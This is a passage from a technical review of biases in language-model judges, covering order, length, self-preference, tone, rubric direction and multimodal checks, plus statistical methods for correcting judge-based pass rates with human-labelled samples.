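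Robustness rate = pairs with the same verdict before and after the change ÷ all pairs

Consistency rate = pairs with the same verdict in both unchanged runs ÷ all pairs

The consistency rate is essential because judges contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same:

| Judge | Unchanged repeat | Order swapped | Fake citation added | Majority opinion claimed |
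|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 69.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 71.0 |

Fake citations changed 15.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, but running the judge again changed 14.4%, so the citations had little or no measurable effect. For ChatGPT, the figures are 33.8% and 9.4%, which is clear evidence of bias. The citation test used only 150 pairs, so a difference of about five points, like Claude 3.5's, could easily be chance.

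Claude 3.5 was the most resistant to swapped order and fake citations but the least resistant to a statement in the prompt that most people preferred one answer. A moderation team that shows its judge the annotators' majority label would need to know about this weakness, which an overall robustness score would not show.

### Order of presentation

The best-known test of whether answer order affects a model judge's verdict is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 wrote two similar answers to each of 80 questions, and each judge compared them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

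The assistants' names, as well as the order of the answers, affected Claude-v1's judgements. When the researchers renamed "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first (28.7% against 11.2%).

The test is hard because both answers came from the same model, and people sometimes couldn't tell them apart either. But explanations from two versions of one moderation system can be just as similar. Ye and colleagues also found that the bias grew when judges had to choose among three or four answers, with most robustness rates below 50%. A judge choosing at random would also repeat its choice less often with more options, so not all of the drop in robustness is due to position.

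The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Any other result becomes a tie. This prevents order from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judge runs and can leave few winners. In the test above, 35% of GPT-4's verdicts and about 76% of Claude-v1's would become ties.

With this rule, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of votes on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, compared with 81% agreement between two experts. Those figures cover only votes in which both sides chose a winner, which were 64% of GPT-4's comparisons with people. When Zheng and colleagues included ties and inconsistent verdicts, agreement fell to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between experts. GPT-4 still agreed with experts at least as often as they agreed with each other, but the 85% figure alone would lead a reader to expect far more usable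 verdicts than GPT-4 gives.

Randomising the order adds no cost. Individual verdicts remain biased, but the bias favours each system equally often, so it mostly cancels out over many pairs. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call about four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues caution that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

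### Length

To test whether model judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. The new answer only repeated the list, so a judge had no good reason to prefer it. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred it in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two.

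Ye and colleagues lengthened answers in a similar way and found smaller effects. GPT-4o kept its verdict in 97.7% of pairs and Qwen2, the most affected judge, in 88.4%. One answer in each pair was clearly better, so added length was less likely to change the verdict. As the added text grew longer, some judges chose the padded answer more often and others chose it less often. A single correction for length would therefore improve some judges and make others worse.

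*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, lists length control among the usual remedies, along with randomizing the order of answers and hiding which model wrote each one. There is less evidence for length control than for swapping the order. A word limit alone may not be enough, since it left large differences in length in the Reddit study. Researchers can also remove the effect of length statistically, but that may remove real differences in quality, since a longer explanation may name a target that a shorter one leaves out. A team could instead repeat the list experiment by adding restatements to a sample of its own explanations and checking whether the scores rise.

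### The judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to each model's answers. Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher than people did, and GPT-4 gave its own a rate 10% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to establish that models prefer their own answers.

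Ye and colleagues compared the score each judge gave its own answers with the score other models gave the same answers. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64, against 6.58 from the others. Claude 3.5 gave itself 7.04 against 6.55, and GPT-4o gave itself 7.01 against 6.89. ChatGPT scored itself lower than the others did, at 5.21 against 5.72. The paper's error rate ignores the direction of the difference, so ChatGPT appears to have a larger "self-enhancement" bias (8.9%) than Claude 3.5 (7.5%).

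A generous judge will also seem to favour itself on this measure. To separate generosity from self-preference, researchers can subtract how much the judge overrates everyone else:

Self-preference = (judge's score − others' score, for its own answers) − (judge's score − others' score, for other models' answers)

Qwen2 scored its own answers 1.06 points higher than the other judges did. If it also scored other models' answers 0.80 points higher than the other judges did, its self-preference would be only 0.26 points. Ye and colleagues also normalised the scores and report that most models still favoured their own answers, even when the writer's name was hidden. A judge can still respond to a familiar style. Ye and colleagues recommend using different models to write and to judge.

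*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a way to correct judges that researchers can't replace. A judge that favours its own family of models will be too confident whenever it picks an answer from that family. The method adjusts the judge's confidence afterwards for many groups of answers at once, including groups defined by position, length and model family. It reduced errors in confidence even for groups the researchers had not specified, and made the judge better at predicting human preferences.

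### Authority and tone

Invented citations influenced judges more when they looked like books or quotations than when they were web addresses. An explanation of a hateful post might similarly score higher if it cites a policy rule or a report on extremist slogans, whether or not the source supports it. A judge that receives only the post and the explanation can't check what the source says.

Emotional wording affected most judges more than citations did. When Ye and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the six judges kept only 65% to 80% of their verdicts, compared with at least 97% when the answers were unchanged. They usually marked the emotional version down, most of all when it expressed fear. Whether this is a bias is debatable, since a person might reasonably prefer the plain version of a maths answer to one rewritten to include the phrase "the cruelty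 of reality". Still, an indignant explanation of a racist post could lose points for its tone, in addition to the penalty for offensive wording that the HARM study found in reward models.

Style also affects judges that grade safety. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of chatbots' answers could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset, meaning that it missed up to 24 more of every 100 harmful answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested safety judges with superficial features such as apologies and extra words, and found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more resistant to these features. A high correlation with human ratings therefore can't replace a controlled test, especially if only one of the systems being compared habitually apologises, as Llama 2 Chat did in the counter-narrative contests.

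### Direction of the scale

A rubric usually gives 5 to the best explanations and 1 to the worst. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so that 1 meant "excellent". They then subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back to the usual scale. After this conversion, a judge that follows the descriptions should give an explanation the same score under either rubric.

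The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks and compared each reversal with a plain repeat. GPT-4o mini gave the same score to 90% of news summaries when it repeated the task, but to 65% after the reversal. Agreement fell from 98% to 81% for Gemma 4 31B and from 86% to 82% for GPT-5.4, though the GPT-5.4 drop could be due to chance. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 the drop was statistically reliable and larger than two points.

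Without the repeat, the comparison would be misleading. Gemma and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, but Gemma's scores were far more stable without reversal, so reversal affected Gemma about four times as much.

In a benchmark with a separate rubric for each question, GPT-4o mini's rankings of systems under the normal and reversed scales had a Kendall correlation of only 0.286. This is a concern for the meme studies because GPT-4o mini graded explanations in the tests of both ExPO-HM and ProKDA. Nobody has compared the two scales on explanations of memes, where the differences between systems may be larger.

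The effect also depended on the criterion. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest when they rated whether a summary was consistent with its source, and larger for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge may rely less on the numbers when it has a text to check against. If so, asking whether an explanation matches the post should be safer than asking how good it is. But the hypothesis doesn't fit all their data, since safety ratings were among the most affected even though the criteria for safety were fairly explicit.

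Their remedy is to score everything in both directions and average the results. On the two benchmarks with graded human ratings, this raised the correlation between single scores and people's ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.04. On the other three, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. Some of the accuracy gain may come from having fewer ties, since averages can take more values than whole numbers. The method is easy to apply but doubles the amount of scoring.

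### Favourite numbers

Some judges give certain numbers too often whatever they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking five open models for random numbers within the scoring range. If a scale has k possible scores and the model produces the number y with probability P(y), the correction is

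B(y) = log(1/k) − log P(y)

On a five-point scale, each number should come up 20% of the time. If a model gives a 4 half the time, B(4) is log(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or −0.92. At full strength, the correction multiplies the weight of a 4 by 0.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The researchers tuned the strength on human-labelled examples.

Rating how similar two sentences are was the task closest to comparing an explanation with a reference. On this task, the correction raised the average Spearman correlation with people from 0.62 to 0.72 when the prompt for random numbers also described the task. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four judges rose only from about 0.75 to 0.78. For rating how helpful chatbots' answers were, the average rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. The correction seems most useful for a judge that strongly prefers certain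 numbers, and it requires access to the model's word probabilities.

### Changes that should alter the verdict

Besides checking that a judge's verdict is stable, researchers need to make changes that should affect the verdict and check that it changes. A judge that called every pair of answers a tie would be useless, even though the answers' order, length or tone would never affect its verdict.

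Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, on medical conversations. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time.

The researchers then kept the answers the same and reversed the criteria. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed for only 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. A coin toss would have reversed it half the time, so the judge mostly repeated its verdict regardless of the criteria. Small models wrote the altered texts. The researchers checked these texts for quality, but some of the failures may still come from ambiguous criteria or badly made answers. Stronger judges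 might do much better.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the rubric alone, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of bias, because answers meet some criteria less often than others. The wording of a criterion can therefore help predict even an unbiased judge's verdict.

For memes, a judge should need the picture. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges that take both images and text. They had each judge score answers to questions about an image, then removed or replaced part of the input. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, they measured the share of the possible drop that occurred:

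Drop = (y − ŷ) ÷ (y − 1), or 0 if the score rose

| Judge | Picture blacked out | Unrelated picture | Picture and question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

GPT-5.1's 0.19 corresponds to a fall from 9 to only about 7.5, even though the judge could no longer see what the answer described. A judge that is given the meme therefore may not check the explanation against it. A team can test for this by showing the judge a different picture for each of a few dozen memes.

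### The Judge Reliability Harness

Researchers at RAND have built a tool that runs many of these tests automatically. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. GPT-4o mini rewrote answers from existing benchmarks, for example by adding blank lines, paraphrasing, lengthening them, or changing the content so that the correct grade was reversed. The tool also submitted some unchanged answers repeatedly.

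The table shows the average share of grades that matched the expected grade. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain answers to dangerous requests, and the judges mainly graded these answers pass or fail. PERSUADE contains school essays, graded from 1 to 6.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, repeated | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
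| Paraphrased | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Lengthened | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Grade reversed | 63% | 50% | not tested |

The table gives only limited support for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes of layout disrupt judges more than changes of wording. On FORTRESS, the judges did worse with paraphrases than with any new layout. On PERSUADE, they did about as badly on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones, so the new layout may not have caused the poor results.

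The harness also doesn't distinguish inconsistency from disagreement with the expected grade. It compares each grade with the expected one, not with the judge's earlier grade, so a judge that gives the same unexpected grade every time fails the repeat test.

The paper reports only ten answers per test, although the HarmBench percentages suggest 15, so each answer changes a score by at least six percentage points. The most worrying figure is the 50% for reversed grades on FORTRESS, which is no better than guessing on a pass-or-fail task. With so few answers, all rewritten by a small model, this figure is not a reliable error rate, but it does justify a larger test. The tool may be more useful than these first results, since a team can run it on its own judge, rubric and explanations.

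### BiasScope

All these tests depend on someone suspecting a particular bias. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for other biases. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit a known bias, for instance by making it longer. When the judge picks that answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on its reasoning. The teacher looks for new biases in these explanations. It tests each one by rewriting a separate set of answers to exploit it, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises.

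The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. Exploiting them raised average error rates by 4.5 to 10.8 points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate, for example, rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. These increases are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers kept any bias that raised the error rate at all and reported the average on the same test pairs they had used to select the biases.

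One of the biases was a preference for answers that repeat the exact words of a source or reference. If a judge of explanations has this bias, it shares the main weakness of overlap metrics, which is the weakness researchers chose it to avoid.

Lai and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, designed to exploit judges' biases. Four of five stronger models did no better than guessing on it. The test cases were chosen to trigger the biases, so the results show that the judges have them but not how often ordinary text would trigger them. Training a judge on examples of the biases reduced their effect.

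### Panels and reference answers

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of different models instead of a single judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right 80% of the time.

The evidence from safety grading is closer to the second case. In the RAND study, the best panel of three was 90.6% accurate on transcripts of AI agents, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. *Safer or Luckier?* found that choosing panel members for their resistance to superficial features improved reliability but didn't remove the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), averaging several judges didn't fix their failures on answers produced by attacks on chatbots. A panel can reduce one model's preference for its own style, but it can't correct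 an error that its members share, such as a wrong reference in the meme studies.

Reference answers helped more in one small experiment. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, for 20 judgments. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in six, often because it copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. When it first solved the problem in a separate session and received that solution as a reference, it failed in only three.

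A judge of explanations could do the same by first writing its own account of the post. This might help it reject empty texts, such as the useless affirmations that fooled judges in HarmMetric Eval. But this approach works only if the judge can interpret the post correctly on its own.

### Correcting a pass rate

If a judge's errors can't be removed, researchers can measure them on a human-labelled sample and adjust the results. Suppose the judge passes or fails each explanation. Its sensitivity is the share of good explanations that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good explanations that pass with bad ones that slip through:

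Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a system's explanations, the true share of good explanations is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. As a check, 500 of every 1,000 explanations would then be good, and the judge would pass 450 of them. It would also pass 150 of the 500 bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

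The error can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on the system's true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same sensitivity and specificity and show that this judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it.

The correction can't be more precise than the human labels allow. In the example above, with 100 good and 100 bad labelled explanations, Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of about 50% ± 9 points, however many explanations the judge grades. If those 200 explanations were a random sample from the system, the human labels alone would give ± 7 points, so the researchers would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge.

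They can do better by combining the two sources. A method called PPI++ starts with the pass rate that people gave the sample, then adjusts it for how typical the sample was:

Estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on sample)

Suppose people pass 52% of the sample, while the judge passes 62% of the sample but only 60% of all explanations. The sample was then probably a little better than average. With the best λ for this judge, about 0.6, the estimate falls to 51%. The interval shrinks to about ± 5.5 points, as if people had labelled 320 explanations instead of 200.

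Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, using the labelled sample to rule out implausible error rates. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

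All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Raters often disagree about what makes an explanation good, and their inconsistency will look like errors by the judge. The raters also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 judgments that differed from theirs, the people were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

### When the correction reverses a ranking

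Comparing two systems is riskier, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose 50% of X's explanations are right and 45% of Y's are. The judge passes 90% of the right explanations from both systems, but it rejects 90% of X's wrong explanations and only 70% of Y's, perhaps because Y's are longer and sound more confident. X's pass rate is then 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 50%, and Y's is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55, or 57%.

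| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 45% |
| Judge's pass rate | 50% | 57% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.8 | 43% | 53% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 50% | 45% |

The worse system appears to lead by seven points. If the researchers pool their labelled sample and correct both systems' scores using the average specificity, the false lead grows to ten points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here, so it enlarges any gap the judge's bias has created.

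Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measures judges by the same quantity, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. At 0.09, the correction turns a one-point error in the pass rate into one of about 11 points. In the worst case, a shared correction put the weaker model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order.

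Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in specificity between 0.9 and 0.7, researchers would need about 60 bad explanations from each system, or roughly 120 labelled explanations per system if half are bad.

That is enough to detect the problem, but not to establish which system is better. If the two systems explain different posts, reliably detecting a true difference between 50% and 45% with human labels alone takes about 1,560 labelled explanations per system. Combining the labels with a very large number of this judge's verdicts, separately for each system, would reduce the number of human-labelled explanations needed to about 780 per system.
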